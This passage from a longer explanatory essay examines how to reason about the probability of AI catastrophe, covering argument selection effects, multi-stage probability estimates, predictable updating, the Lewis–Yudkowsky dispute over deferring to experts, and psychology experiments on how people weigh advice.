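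She also needs to decide which perspectives are independent. Four reasons for calm that all assume the future will resemble the past amount to little more than one reason, just as experts who make the same errors provide less evidence than the same number of independent experts.

### Who went looking for the arguments

The five-step argument reached Ruth because people had worked on it for years and others had found it persuasive enough to pass on. In January 2023, the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* that this kind of selection should make people suspicious. He wrote that a small group of intelligent people had spent a long time developing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no group had put the same effort into finding arguments that it isn't.

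He quotes a discussion among members of Samotsvety, his forecasting group, about how such an imbalance arises. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and thinks the chance is below one in a million usually moves on to something else. The people who stay to study it are mostly those who found it plausible. When a passing neuroscientist or engineer raises an objection, they have an answer ready, and the objector has no reason to spend years improving the objection. The people who stayed can therefore win every such exchange and still be wrong. The discussion compares them to Christian apologists, who have rebuttals for all the usual objections partly because few people make a career of arguing against them.

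Suppose, as in the opening arithmetic, that an argument for a false claim has a 6% chance of convincing Ruth, but supporters of the claim try ten arguments and show her the best. If the ten succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one would convince her is 46%. If the claim is true, at least one almost certainly would. Finding the best argument convincing should therefore raise her credence from 5% to only about 10%, instead of the 34% that a single randomly chosen argument would justify. With twenty attempts, she should end up at about 7%. Ruth needs to know roughly how many arguments people tried before they found this one, and she usually can't find out.

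The conclusion can be true despite this selection. In the discussion that Sempere quotes, someone mentions that defenders of evolution also built up many rebuttals to creationists, and they were right. A new scientific theory usually has more enthusiasts than dedicated critics at first, whether or not it turns out to be true. Selection can also favor the opposite view, because people who think AI is safe are more willing to build it.

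Sempere still put the risk of doom at about 10%. He objected to people who put it at 80% or more, and admitted he was largely reacting to ideas from 2016 to 2019 that perhaps nobody still held. He also distrusted long chains of reasoning whose concepts might not fit the systems people end up building. Some early arguments imagined an AI that pursues one goal as efficiently as possible, and he doubted how far they applied to systems that learn from large amounts of data.

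### Multiplying the steps

Harms was answering a review by a blogger who calls himself Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger agrees that the danger is dreadful, but he puts the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at only 2.6%. He reaches that figure by listing five things that could prevent this outcome and estimating the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have failed.

| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does, if the earlier ones fail | Risk remaining |
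|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better methods make them safe in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| People see a near-miss and shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He remarks that even a 90% chance of things going wrong at each stage would give only 59%, which is exactly Ruth's sum.

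Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. As Harms quotes him, people who reason this way adjust their estimates for later stages too little after supposing that the earlier ones have gone badly. They also forget that a disaster can happen in other ways, and they give every stage a middling probability, so anything looks unlikely if the list of stages is long enough.

The first mistake is easy to make with the second and third rows. Suppose there is a 70% chance that making AI safe is fairly easy, in which case both ordinary training and the better methods would work. If it is hard, ordinary training fails and the better methods have a 20% chance of working. Overall, the better methods then have a 76% chance of working. But if ordinary training has already failed, the problem must be hard, so their chance is only 20%. Replacing the second 70% in the table with 20%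 raises the final answer from 2.6% to 6.9%.

Bentham's Bulldog knows about the fallacy and says he did assume that the earlier stages had failed. Harms doubts that he did, because some of the reasons for hope at the third stage, such as shaping an AI's drives by reinforcement learning, had supposedly already failed at the second. Harms would merge the two stages into one row with a 91% chance of success. The overall estimate would stay the same, but readers could see more easily that 91% is a very confident claim.

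Harms mentions other routes to disaster: people using an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, one dangerous system among many safe ones, and a gradual loss of human control with no single moment of defeat. Bentham's Bulldog separately puts the risk from misuse at 8%, so someone estimating the total risk from AI should start nearer 10% than 2.6%.

Splitting up an event can also make it look too likely. If somebody gives humanity a cautious-sounding 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, the chance of catastrophe within the century comes to 63%. Harms uses this example to show that people can't rely on rough impressions to estimate each part of a detailed story. Yet he attacks the 60% estimate for a shutdown in a similar way, by listing five things that would all have to go right and noting that five 80% chances multiply to about one in three.

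Bentham's Bulldog replies that people also make the opposite mistake of accepting a detailed story without multiplying the probabilities of its parts. He is right that avoiding multiplication doesn't solve the problem. When a breakdown into steps gives a low number, Sempere thinks one should consider both that the method may be biased and that the outcome may really require many things to go wrong. Ruth can check her estimate by dividing the question differently. Harms suggests asking only whether people will build superintelligence, and whether things will turn out well if they do. The numbers in the table imply that the chance of catastrophe if people build it is just under 3%. Somebody who finds that absurdly low should change at least one number in the table.

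### Expecting to be more worried later

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar check on himself. In a 2021 report, he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of system by then at 65%. Together these imply that he would be about 92% confident that humanity would be all right if such systems were built. He realised that he would be far more frightened than that if he actually faced a machine that could outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he concludes that people who expect to be more worried later should often be more worried now.

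His example concerns GPT-6, which did not exist at the time. Suppose someone thinks it has an 80% chance of being "scary smart", and would put the risk of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. They should already put the risk at 42%. Someone who says 10% today, but fully expects such a model to arrive and frighten them into saying 50%, is inconsistent.

One's credence now must equal the average of one's possible future credences, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a sceptic is at 1% and thinks there is a chance p that he will later be at 10% or higher. Those futures alone contribute at least p × 10% to the average, so p can't be more than one in ten. In general, nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their credence will ever grow x times larger. Carlsmith applies this to a sceptic's published estimate of one in five million. Someone with that credence should be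 at least 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that would take them above 0.2%. The same limit applies to extreme pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should think there is at most a 1% chance that their credence will ever fall to 99%.

But the likely direction of a change can be predictable even when the possible changes average out to zero. Carlsmith, who credits Katja Grace with the example, describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One in ten such waterfalls is fatal, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign after a mile. The passengers will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. They have no reason to say 10% already, because there is a 20% chance that a sign will bring their estimate down to zero. Someone who expects advanced AI but thinks it will probably be safe can similarly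 expect to grow a little more worried as it approaches, but this would not explain a jump from 1% to 50%.

Applying the rule to numbers that people make up on the spot is also risky. If you press someone for the chance that the next president will be a potato, they may say one in 10⁵⁰ and then one in 10⁴⁰ without having received astonishing evidence in between. Carlsmith more than doubled his own 5% estimate soon after publishing it, and he would rather admit he was wrong than stay near the old number to be consistent.

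Finally, the rule applies only if Ruth expects her later judgement to be better than her present one. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane but shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Sempere says that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI, and he suspects social pressure. Suppose Ruth expects that a month there would take her from 60% to 80%. If she expects this because the people there know things that she doesn't, she should raise her credence now. But if she thinks the month would persuade her whether or not the danger was real, she should stay at 60%, and try to stay there afterwards.

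## The dispute over deferring to experts, in general and on AI risk

Ruth could avoid most of this checking by taking her opinion of AI from the experts. In 2017 two writers gave opposite advice about doing so. Gregory Lewis thinks people should nearly always believe what a well-chosen group of experts would agree on, and count their own view as one vote among many. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends first asking whether the experts' field rewards people for finding the right answer. He calls the opposing outlook "modest epistemology" and thinks it makes people trust institutions that don't deserve it.

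### Why Lewis counts his own view only once

In Lewis's main example, two equally good judges, Adam and Beatrice, disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After they have told each other everything they noticed, Adam still puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. An outsider, Oliver, knows these numbers and that the two are equally reliable, but he has not seen the tree. He has no reason to favour either of them, so he should say 0.6. If they argued about ten thousand trees, he would make smaller errors by taking the midpoint each time than by leaning towards Adam. Adam knows everything Oliver knows about who is reliable, and being Adam is no evidence about trees, so he and Beatrice should both move to 0.6.

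Kelly objected that such compromises throw away the original evidence. Lewis replies that Adam's 0.8 already reflects what he saw of the leaves and the bark. If Adam moves to 0.6 but then goes back up to 0.7 because the leaves still look convincing, he has used the leaves twice and given his own reading three quarters of the weight instead of half.

Lewis adds that Oliver could make money from any disagreement that remained. For example, he could buy a ticket from Beatrice for 50 cents that pays a dollar if the tree is an oak, and sell it to Adam for 70 cents. Both would think they had a good deal, and Oliver would gain 20 cents whatever the tree was. This shows that Adam and Beatrice lose by disagreeing, but not which probability they should agree on, since agreeing on 0.8 would protect them from Oliver just as well as agreeing on the midpoint. The case for the midpoint depends on their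 being equally reliable. In the story they are, but Ruth hasn't been told how her reliability compares with that of the sceptics.

Lewis compares one's own opinion to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who can read the clock learns practically nothing more from the sundial. The formula for combining estimates gives roughly the same result. If the sundial's errors are ten times as large as the clock's and unrelated to them, the sundial should get about 1% of the weight.

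He does not want people simply to copy the experts' average. He imagines a population of perfect reasoners who all hold the correct credence, then wake up with damaged minds, different opinions and no memory of what they used to think. They could work back towards the original credence by looking for patterns. If the least damaged people tended to have the highest credences, the original was probably higher still. Similarly, if people who knew more about AI were more worried, Ruth might reasonably end up above the experts' average. But Sempere's point about who stays to study the subject applies here.

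### What a critic of the experts has to show

Introductory economics students learn a simple argument against the minimum wage, which is that employers will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less to them than the legal minimum. Yet Lewis cites a poll of 38 leading economists who were about evenly divided on whether a higher minimum would make it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. All of them know the simple argument, so a student who finds it decisive is more likely to be missing something they know than to have discovered a mistake that half the profession overlooked.

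The student might answer that ideology has corrupted economics. Lewis would then ask "How are you better?", since the student may be just as biased as the professionals and knows less. If economists have a poor record of prediction, the student needs a better one. Even if only the experts are biased, they may still be more likely to be right. A drug company, for example, wants favourable results whether or not its drug works, but they are easier to get if it does. A critic who is better placed than the professionals may still know less than some other group, such as thoughtful outsiders who have studied the question for years.

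If the critic instead has evidence that the experts haven't seen, Lewis thinks he should predict what they will believe once they see it, correct for his fondness for his own ideas, and adopt the resulting view. He can then publish the evidence to test his prediction. Lewis also describes a bet, which he credits to Pablo Stafforini, in which a contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's work. The sceptic pays the fee if the expert moves substantially towards the contrarian's view, and otherwise the contrarian pays.

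This would give Ruth some feedback within weeks on a question that may stay open for decades. But it would measure only whether her argument persuades experts, and a sound argument can fail that test if the whole field makes the same mistake. Yudkowsky thinks such fields are common and that people can learn to recognise them.

### Asking whether a field would have found the answer

He starts with a field he would never bet against, the short-term pricing of large companies' shares. Anyone who spots a mispriced share can make money by trading it, and the trading corrects the price. Firms therefore pay physicists and programmers huge sums to look for these errors, and they soon learn whether they were right. A reader who thinks he can foresee a 5% move in Microsoft's share price over the next two months should first doubt his own reasoning. *Inadequate Equilibria* compares the supposed opportunity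 to a $20 bill that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station, which someone would have picked up if it were real.

So Yudkowsky and Lewis would give the same advice to a mother who wants to bet against Google, but they disagree about the Bank of Japan. Yudkowsky, who is not an economist, believed that the bank was creating too little money and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars. A friend asked how he could claim to know. He answered that nobody was in a position to correct the bank's mistake the way traders correct share prices. Only the bank controls the money supply, and its governors earn no bonus if the economy grows. An outsider who sees the mistake cannot profit from it, since share prices already reflect the bad policy, and could not correct it by trading anyway. The mistake could therefore last for years even though people could see it. Yudkowsky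 had learned of it by reading economists' blogs, especially Scott Sumner's, and deciding whom to believe.

Less than a month after the exchange, the bank came under new leadership and began creating money on a vast scale. Yudkowsky reports that real output, which had been falling, then grew by 2.3%. He admits that he picked the example because it suited him. A commenter on *Inadequate Equilibria* doubts that the earlier policy was such a disaster. The commenter points out that output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year between 1992 and 2007, against 2.0% in the United States, and that unemployment never rose above 5.6%. A single spell of growth can also have other causes.

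As Yudkowsky says, Nobel laureates had also criticised the bank's policy, so he was siding with one group of economists against another. Even if the bank was wrong, this was not a case of an amateur outdoing the experts. Lewis recommends having little confidence in any answer when experts are divided. Someone who followed that advice might have given the critics about even odds, while Yudkowsky was nearly sure they were right, but neither method would have led a person to trust the bank.

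His third case is his wife's severe seasonal depression. An hour a day in front of a small light box had not helped, but sunlight in Chile had. He could find no study of much stronger artificial light, so he spent about $600 and hung 130 LED bulbs in their home. *Inadequate Equilibria* reports that her symptoms mostly went away in the first winter, and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. He would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably for other people.

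But a modest person could have bought the bulbs too. Someone who gave them only a 10% chance of ending a crippling illness might still gladly pay $600 to try them. Lewis's rule is about what to believe, and it doesn't forbid cheap experiments. Yudkowsky complains that in practice, modest people assume a doctor would already have suggested anything that worked, so they never experiment.

### Whether modesty proves too much

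Yudkowsky also attacks modesty as a general rule. In his version, roughly, people who think they reason better than most should assume they are wrong as often as people who think this are on average. They may not cite anything that distinguishes them from the rest of that group, since the others would all claim to be different too.

This rule has absurd results. Nearly everyone who has believed they were a superhuman intelligence has been mentally ill, so the first machine that really was one would have to conclude that it was a psychiatric patient. The rule also implies that if a third of the moments when people think they are awake occur in dreams, you should now see a one-in-three chance that you are asleep. But people who are awake have much evidence that dreamers lack, even if dreamers don't notice its absence.

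An advocate of modesty once told Yudkowsky that everyone should treat their own opinion as one signal among billions. When Yudkowsky asked why he didn't then believe in God, as most people do, the man replied, "Just no," which meant he was trusting his own reasoning. Yudkowsky answers the worry that a crank could also use this excuse to trust his own reasoning by quoting a saying among programmers that no language will ever make it difficult to write bad code. Likewise, no rule of reasoning can stop a determined crank from misusing it, so Ruth should not give up a good reason merely because a crank could claim to have one.

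These are good arguments against the rule Yudkowsky states, but Lewis does not hold that rule. Lewis thinks people should weigh others' opinions by their knowledge, ability and biases, and by whether they reached those opinions independently. Most people believe in God, but Lewis puts the probability that God exists at about 10%, largely because believers take the idea from one another. Several readers of Yudkowsky's book also complained that he had confused modesty with following the majority. One of them discussed his story about disagreeing with a colleague, Anna Salamon, over how to teach a class on ignoring sunk costs. Yudkowsky spent two months on a script that failed, and concluded that he should defer to her more. He said that modesty would not have helped, because outsiders would have bet on him. The reader replied that a modest person would have asked an experienced teacher.

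Yudkowsky and Lewis still disagree about which facts about herself Ruth may use in deciding how far to trust her own reasoning. Yudkowsky thinks he may count having studied common errors of reasoning and practised avoiding them. Lewis would want evidence that an outsider could check, such as a forecasting score, because most confident people can describe some training or method they think sets them apart. Ruth has studied the argument carefully, but by Lewis's standard this hardly counts, since many of the sceptics could say the same.

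Yudkowsky suggests why modesty appeals to people only after making these arguments. He thinks one cause is a fear of failure greater than the consequences warrant. He describes someone who liked physics but was training as a nurse because success there was certain. The other is resentment of people who attempt more than their standing seems to entitle them to. On this account, "Who are you to think so?" can sound like a question about evidence when it is about rank. As a sign of this, he says people often accuse one another of overconfidence but hardly ever of underconfidence.

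He says he urges most of the people who come to him for advice to aim higher, and he may be right about many of them. But people are also pushed toward overconfidence, because employers and voters reward those who sound sure of themselves. If half the public is 90% sure of some claim and the other half is 90% sure of its opposite, only half of them are right, so on average they are overconfident. Ruth may be keeping her estimate low because she fears ridicule, or high because it is exciting to know something terrible that others miss.

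### The personal judgement inside each method

Almost every field has some bad incentives, so a critic who looks for them will find them. Yudkowsky warns that someone who sees the same failure everywhere might as well be blind. He suggests that most people will make an original improvement on what civilisation knows at most twice in a lifetime, because it takes years of work. Perhaps once a year, somebody might piece together a better answer for their own use from the work of existing dissenters. Choosing a side in a dispute between experts is much easier than working out a better answer, and can happen often.

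In his own experience, doctors have sometimes known better than he did and sometimes not. He once feared that his girlfriend was having a stroke while the emergency staff seemed unconcerned, and she turned out to have a migraine. But he accepted a dermatologist's treatment for eight years before finding online that an antifungal shampoo would clear up his dandruff. He concludes that he has to check each time, because doctors' competence varies so much compared with what he can find out for himself.

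This limits how often he should overrule the experts, but it doesn't tell him when. Bad incentives can explain why the experts might be wrong, but he would still need a reason to think his own answer was more likely to be right. Lewis distinguishes two kinds of failure. In one, nobody has looked closely. Public health experts know a great deal about smoking but usually much less about nicotine itself, so an amateur might overtake most of them fairly quickly, though probably not the few who specialise in it. In the other, many experts have looked and gone wrong. The amateur would do better by ignoring them only if their work had almost no connection with the truth, which Lewis thinks is rare. So adequacy analysis does reintroduce the self-trust it was meant to restrain, because whoever uses it must still answer "How are you better?"

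Both men appeal to results. Lewis says the successful contrarians he knows of are right more often than chance but less than half the time. Yudkowsky says he hasn't seen modest people achieve more than others. Neither gives a count. If Lewis is right, one should take a good contrarian seriously without believing him. Suppose 5% of all contrarian claims are true, but 30% of one person's have been. His next claim deserves much more attention than most, but it is still probably false.

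Modesty also depends on personal judgement, because someone has to choose the experts. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would probably have denied that anyone could soon build a bomb thousands of times as powerful as existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have disagreed. Most people believe in God, most philosophers don't, and most philosophers of religion do. Lewis discounts the philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to enter that field. This is reasonable, but it means his 10% figure depends on his own judgement.

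Lewis conceded in a public debate with Oliver Habryka, who works on the design of online discussion platforms, that people can adjust whom they count as experts until they get the answer they wanted (Lewis and Habryka, 2018). Habryka accepts much of Lewis's case in principle, but thinks that people who apply it naively will do badly. Even on whether cold fusion is possible, he would be torn between trusting an ordinary physicist and trusting a superforecaster, a generalist with a record of accurate predictions, who had studied the question for a week. Lewis thinks expertise is narrower than that, just as great chess players are not necessarily good at Go.

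They also discussed a friend who searches online for a couple of hours and concludes that Iraq does not have the weapons that intelligence agencies say it has. Lewis said he would give this almost no weight, since thousands of people have opinions on the matter and many have studied it for far longer. He added that if you would ignore a stranger's search, you should ignore your own too. Habryka replied that he knows how his friends think, but rarely sees how a professor reached an opinion. He compared many professors of foreign relations to builders before modern physics, who had put up many buildings but could not explain why an arch stands. Someone who understood the physics, he said, might design a better building after seeing only one.

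In reply, Lewis proposed testing the friends. If they kept being right across many subjects, he too would trust them over the professors, but he had seen no public record of it. Habryka thought good reasoning was easier to recognize than that, for example by a habit of making rough numerical estimates. Lewis's demand is fair for questions like the one about Iraq, because forecasters can build up a record on similar questions, but nobody on either side can pass his test on AI catastrophe.

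### Experts who have never considered the idea

People often say that experts disagree with an idea when the experts have never considered it. Yudkowsky found no study of 130 light bulbs, which is different from finding a doctor who thought they would fail.

If nobody has reported that an idea works, that is stronger evidence against it the more likely it is that somebody has tested it. Suppose a treatment has a 20% chance of working, and researchers who tested it would announce a success but not publish a failure. If it is 95% likely that somebody has tested it, hearing nothing should lower the 20% to about 1%. If it is only 10% likely, hearing nothing should lower it to about 18%. An amateur therefore has more reason to be hopeful about an untested idea about beetles than one about electrons, because there are far more particle physicists than kinds of particle, but far fewer people who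 study insects than insect species.

AI researchers were once silent in this way. *Inadequate Equilibria* says that before 2015 much effort went into making AI more capable and almost none into making sure that its goals were safe. Yudkowsky asks whether he should have inferred that there was no useful work to do. If few researchers had considered the problem, and the field gave them little reason to, he should not have. But such neglect is only a reason to study a danger, and doesn't show that the danger is likely. The neglect also doesn't help Ruth much, because her sceptics know the argument and still give its conclusion a probability below 1%.

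### What a group loses when everyone defers

A policy that makes each person more accurate can make the group less accurate. Habryka mentions information cascades, in which people base their opinions on the opinions of others who did the same.

Suppose a hundred people answer a yes-or-no question in turn. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three, and each hears the earlier answers but not the reasons. If the first two people say yes, the third should say yes even if her own evidence points to no, because their answers reflect two pieces of evidence and she has only one. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her answer, so he should also say yes whatever his own evidence, and so should everyone after him. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. In about one group in five, nearly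 everyone will agree on the wrong answer, though each person has reasoned correctly. If all hundred had written down what their own evidence suggested before hearing any answers, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

This is why people should report their own impressions separately from their all-things-considered credences. Lewis thinks the impressions are usually more useful to publish, because others can combine them with theirs without counting anybody's view twice. The all-things-considered credences are mostly for private use, such as deciding what to do.

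The distinction also lets people work on ideas they think are probably wrong. Lewis quotes Scott Sumner, the economist whose blog Yudkowsky trusted over the Bank of Japan. Sumner says that economists like him should build their own models without regard to the consensus, but that if he were dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy rather than his own. Sumner apparently trusts his own judgment less than Yudkowsky did.

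Not everybody can keep the two numbers separate. Habryka thinks a student who reacts to a strange axiom with disbelief is more likely to become a great mathematician than one who accepts it because others do. Lewis allows that discoverers may need to be overconfident, and suggests that they could work alongside calmer people who judge what they find. He also complains that the community around effective altruism, a movement for doing as much good as possible, preaches independence to outsiders while its members defer to a few admired thinkers. When people who defer in this way are alarmed about AI, their alarm reflects fewer independent opinions than it seems to.

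### What the two methods say about AI catastrophe

To follow Lewis, Ruth first has to decide whose opinions to combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers who build AI put the risk of catastrophe at 5% on average, skilled general forecasters at 1%, and AI safety researchers at 40%. The table shows what she should believe if she gives one group 80% of the weight and each of the others 10%.

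| Group with most of the weight | Ruth's credence |
|---|---|
| Engineers | 8% |
| Forecasters | 5% |
| Safety researchers | 33% |

In every row she has to lower her estimate far below 60%, and her original estimate hardly affects the result. But to reach a negligible figure, below 2%, she would have to nearly ignore the safety researchers, giving them less than 3% of the weight even if the forecasters got all the rest. She might discount the safety researchers for having chosen their field because of what they already believed, as Lewis discounts philosophers of religion, but then she should discount the engineers too.

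Lewis suggests reducing the difficulty with a method he credits to Eric Drexler. A person can work out for herself how the parts of a question fit together and defer only on the probability of each part. For example, astronomers who once thought space travel impossible were right about the acceleration a rocket would need, but they were not experts on whether an engine could produce it. Ruth could use this method by deferring on each of her five steps separately, but she would still have to trust that she had found the right steps.

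Yudkowsky's method starts from what people in the field have reason to get right. A company that sells AI soon learns if its product fails to do what customers want, and loses money if it doesn't fix this, so Ruth should usually believe its engineers about what present systems can do. The incentives to judge the risk of catastrophe correctly are much worse. No one has yet had feedback on such judgments, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out. A company that delays a product for safety bears the cost, while its rivals share the benefit and may take its customers. As with the Bank of Japan, a serious mistake could last even if many people in the industry could see it.

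So Ruth should give the sceptics' agreement less weight than she would give agreement among share traders. However, people who warn about AI get no feedback on catastrophe either, and some of them depend on donors or readers who already share their fears. The method gives her a reason to distrust both groups, so she has to rely on her own judgement of the argument. How far her estimate of the risk may stay above the sceptics' depends on how well she can tell true arguments from false ones, and the experts' poor incentives don't show that she can do this well.

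The result of Lewis's method depends mainly on which groups count as experts and how far to correct for the way their members came to join them. The result of Yudkowsky's depends mainly on how well Ruth can judge a long argument without feedback. People who agree on everything technical could still disagree about both.

Nick Beckstead's proposal to use common sense as a prior falls between the two. Lewis describes it as starting from the view of "elite common sense" and being slow to depart from it without good reason. Someone who follows it gives the opinions of sensible, well-informed people more weight than Yudkowsky would, but can move further from them than strong modesty allows. Suppose that these people put the risk at 3%. If Ruth's argument is ten times as likely to convince her when its conclusion is true as when it is false, she should raise her estimate to about 24%. If it is only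 one and a half times as likely, she should raise it to about 4%.

But she may make this adjustment only if the people who gave the 3% figure had not already taken the argument into account. If they had heard it and found it weak, she would need a reason to trust her judgement of it over theirs. If they had never heard it, their 3% would be little evidence against it. She could find out whether the argument persuades people by adapting Stafforini's bet. She would write down how far she expects a few sensible people to change their estimates, then pay them to study the argument and the best reply to it.

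## Experiments on how people weigh their own judgement

Philosophers and statisticians can tell Ruth how much weight the sceptics' opinions deserve under various assumptions. Psychologists have measured how much weight people actually give to somebody else's opinion. In the standard experiment, a person estimates a quantity, sees another person's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is how far the person moves, as a fraction of the distance between the two estimates:

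weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (other person's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who ignores the other estimate gives it a weight of 0, someone who adopts it gives it 1, and someone who averages the two estimates gives it 0.5.

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of fifteen historical events and paid them for accurate final answers. In his sample question, a student says that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and then learns that another student said 1830. If she changes her answer to 1880, she has moved 25 of the 75 years between them, giving the other student's answer a weight of one third. The canal opened in 1869, so her error falls from 36 years to 11, and it would have fallen to less than two years if she had chosen the midpoint.

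On average, Yaniv's students gave the advice a weight of 0.27, although it came from similar students who were slightly more accurate than they were. Yaniv knew the right dates, so he could calculate the best weights afterwards, and these averaged 0.44. Seeing the advice cut the students' average error from 56 years to 45, and giving it 0.17 more weight would have reduced it by only another one to three years. The exact weight matters more to Ruth, because her estimate is so far from the sceptics'. If she gave a sceptic's estimate of 1% a weight of 0.27, she would move from 60% to 44%, while equal weight would take her to about 30%.

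Psychologists have repeated the experiment with more than 17,000 people, who moved on average 39% of the way towards the advice. The true figure may be lower, because studies that found people taking little advice seem to have gone unpublished. People moved 48% of the way when they had reason to think the advice was good, 37% when they knew nothing about it, and 32% when they had reason to think it was poor, so they treated an unknown adviser almost like a bad one. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that an adviser can lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. Ruth might dismiss a sceptic after one silly remark about AI and then hardly notice several good ones.

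People also weigh advice differently depending on how far it is from their own estimate. In another of Yaniv's experiments, the better-informed half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.33 when it was close to their own estimate, but only 0.17 when it was far away. It makes some sense to suspect a blunder when an answer is wildly different from one's own, but the distance alone doesn't show who made it, as with the diners who astonish each other.

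### Picking one estimate

An average weight of 0.3 on advice could mean that ten people each moved 30% of the way towards the advice, or that seven ignored it and three adopted it completely. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people often choose either their own estimate or the adviser's instead of averaging the two. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues later analysed over 100,000 revisions from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people rejected the advice more often than they compromised. They seldom adopted it completely.

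Soll and Larrick also worked out when each strategy is better. Choosing is better if one person is much more accurate and you can tell which one, or if both tend to make the same mistakes. Otherwise averaging is usually better, because the truth often lies between the two estimates, as it did with the canal. Even if both estimates are too high, the midpoint is no worse than picking one of them at random.

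Credences about a single event are a special case, because the event either happens or doesn't, so the truth never lies between two people's estimates. If there is no catastrophe, Ruth's 60% is off by 0.6 and the sceptic's 1% is off by 0.01. Their midpoint is off by 0.305, which is the average of the two errors, so by this measure averaging gains nothing over picking one at random. Averaging still helps under squared error, which gives large errors more weight. The midpoint's squared error is about 0.09, while the two separate estimates average 0.18.

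### Why people favour their own estimate

Yaniv thinks people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the other person's, so their own seems better supported. This would explain why the students who knew more history took less advice.

In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation. They asked 99 people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them each answer again next to one that supposedly came from another participant. On one question they swapped the labels, so that the person's real answer was attributed to the other participant and an arbitrary number was marked as the person's own. About three quarters of the participants said afterwards that they hadn't noticed.

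If those people had relied on the reasons for their original answer, they should have moved most of the way back to it. They moved only 39% of the way, so they favoured a number they had never chosen because it was presented as theirs. On the ordinary questions, they moved 23% of the way towards the advice. In a second experiment, the false "own" answer was one the person had given for a different country, so both numbers were equally familiar. People moved only 26% of the way back to their original answer. Trouche and colleagues told another group to answer as fast as possible, and that group discounted the advice just as much, which suggests that people weren't quickly inventing reasons for whatever number they believed was theirs.

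Another explanation is that people overrate themselves. According to Trouche and colleagues, Soll and Mannes found that people did overrate their ability relative to their advisers', but that this did not fully explain how little advice they took. In the same experiment, reported in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), people usually averaged two strangers' estimates when they had to combine them, but often ignored advice about their own estimates.

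Trouche and colleagues suggest that people are cautious by default about what others tell them, because others may have different interests. Their experiments provide stronger evidence against the rival explanations than direct evidence for this one. Few people have many reasons for a guess about life expectancy in Brazil, but Ruth has spent many evenings on her argument. Remembered reasons therefore probably influence her more than they influenced these participants.

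People weigh advice more fairly when they have no opinion of their own. Trouche and colleagues report that Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found hardly any bias among people who saw the advice before forming a view. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) also describe an earlier finding that people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight. If everyone were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, eight other opinions would deserve eight ninths of the weight. Ruth already has a view, but she could give all the estimates to someone who doesn't, along with what she knows about each person's record, without saying which estimate is hers.

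### What people who reject a consensus know

These experiments concern ordinary differences of opinion. *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (Light, Fernbach and colleagues, 2022) reports on Americans' views of seven subjects: climate change, nuclear power, genetically modified food, vaccination, evolution, the Big Bang and homeopathy. Participants said how strongly they opposed the scientific consensus and how well they thought they understood the subject, then took a science quiz. Overall, the strongest opponents scored lowest on the quiz but rated their own understanding highest.

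The pattern was clear for genetically modified food but did not hold for climate change, where political loyalties strongly influence what people believe. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* found the reverse for self-rated knowledge, since people who thought they knew more were more likely to accept the scientific view of both genetically modified food and global warming. People who actually knew more were more likely to accept it on food but less likely to on warming. The title of *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* suggests that confidence may go with strong opinions either for or against science.

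We can learn little from this about specialists who dissent. Light and colleagues used a quiz for the general public, on which nearly any scientist would do well, so it can't separate good dissenters from bad ones within a profession. They also chose subjects on which scientists largely agree, and set out to explain opposition to that agreement. It is unclear whether any such agreement exists on AI catastrophe.

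The study is more relevant to Ruth if she is an amateur. Feeling that she understands AI is weak evidence that she does, so she should test herself on questions with known answers. For instance, she could write down how she thinks a current system learns and ask an engineer to mark it. A good mark would show that she differs from the typical opponent in the study, but not that her view is right, because an engineer who disagrees with her would get a good mark too.

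### Looking it up

Ruth could instead check the argument by searching online. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which people judged whether recent news articles were true. Searching online made people more likely to rate false articles as true, by about 19% in the first experiment.

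The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. A new false story may have few reliable pages about it, so a search can return mostly the sites spreading it, especially if someone searches for the exact headline. But *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching for information about them, perhaps because reliable sources on the pandemic were easy to find.

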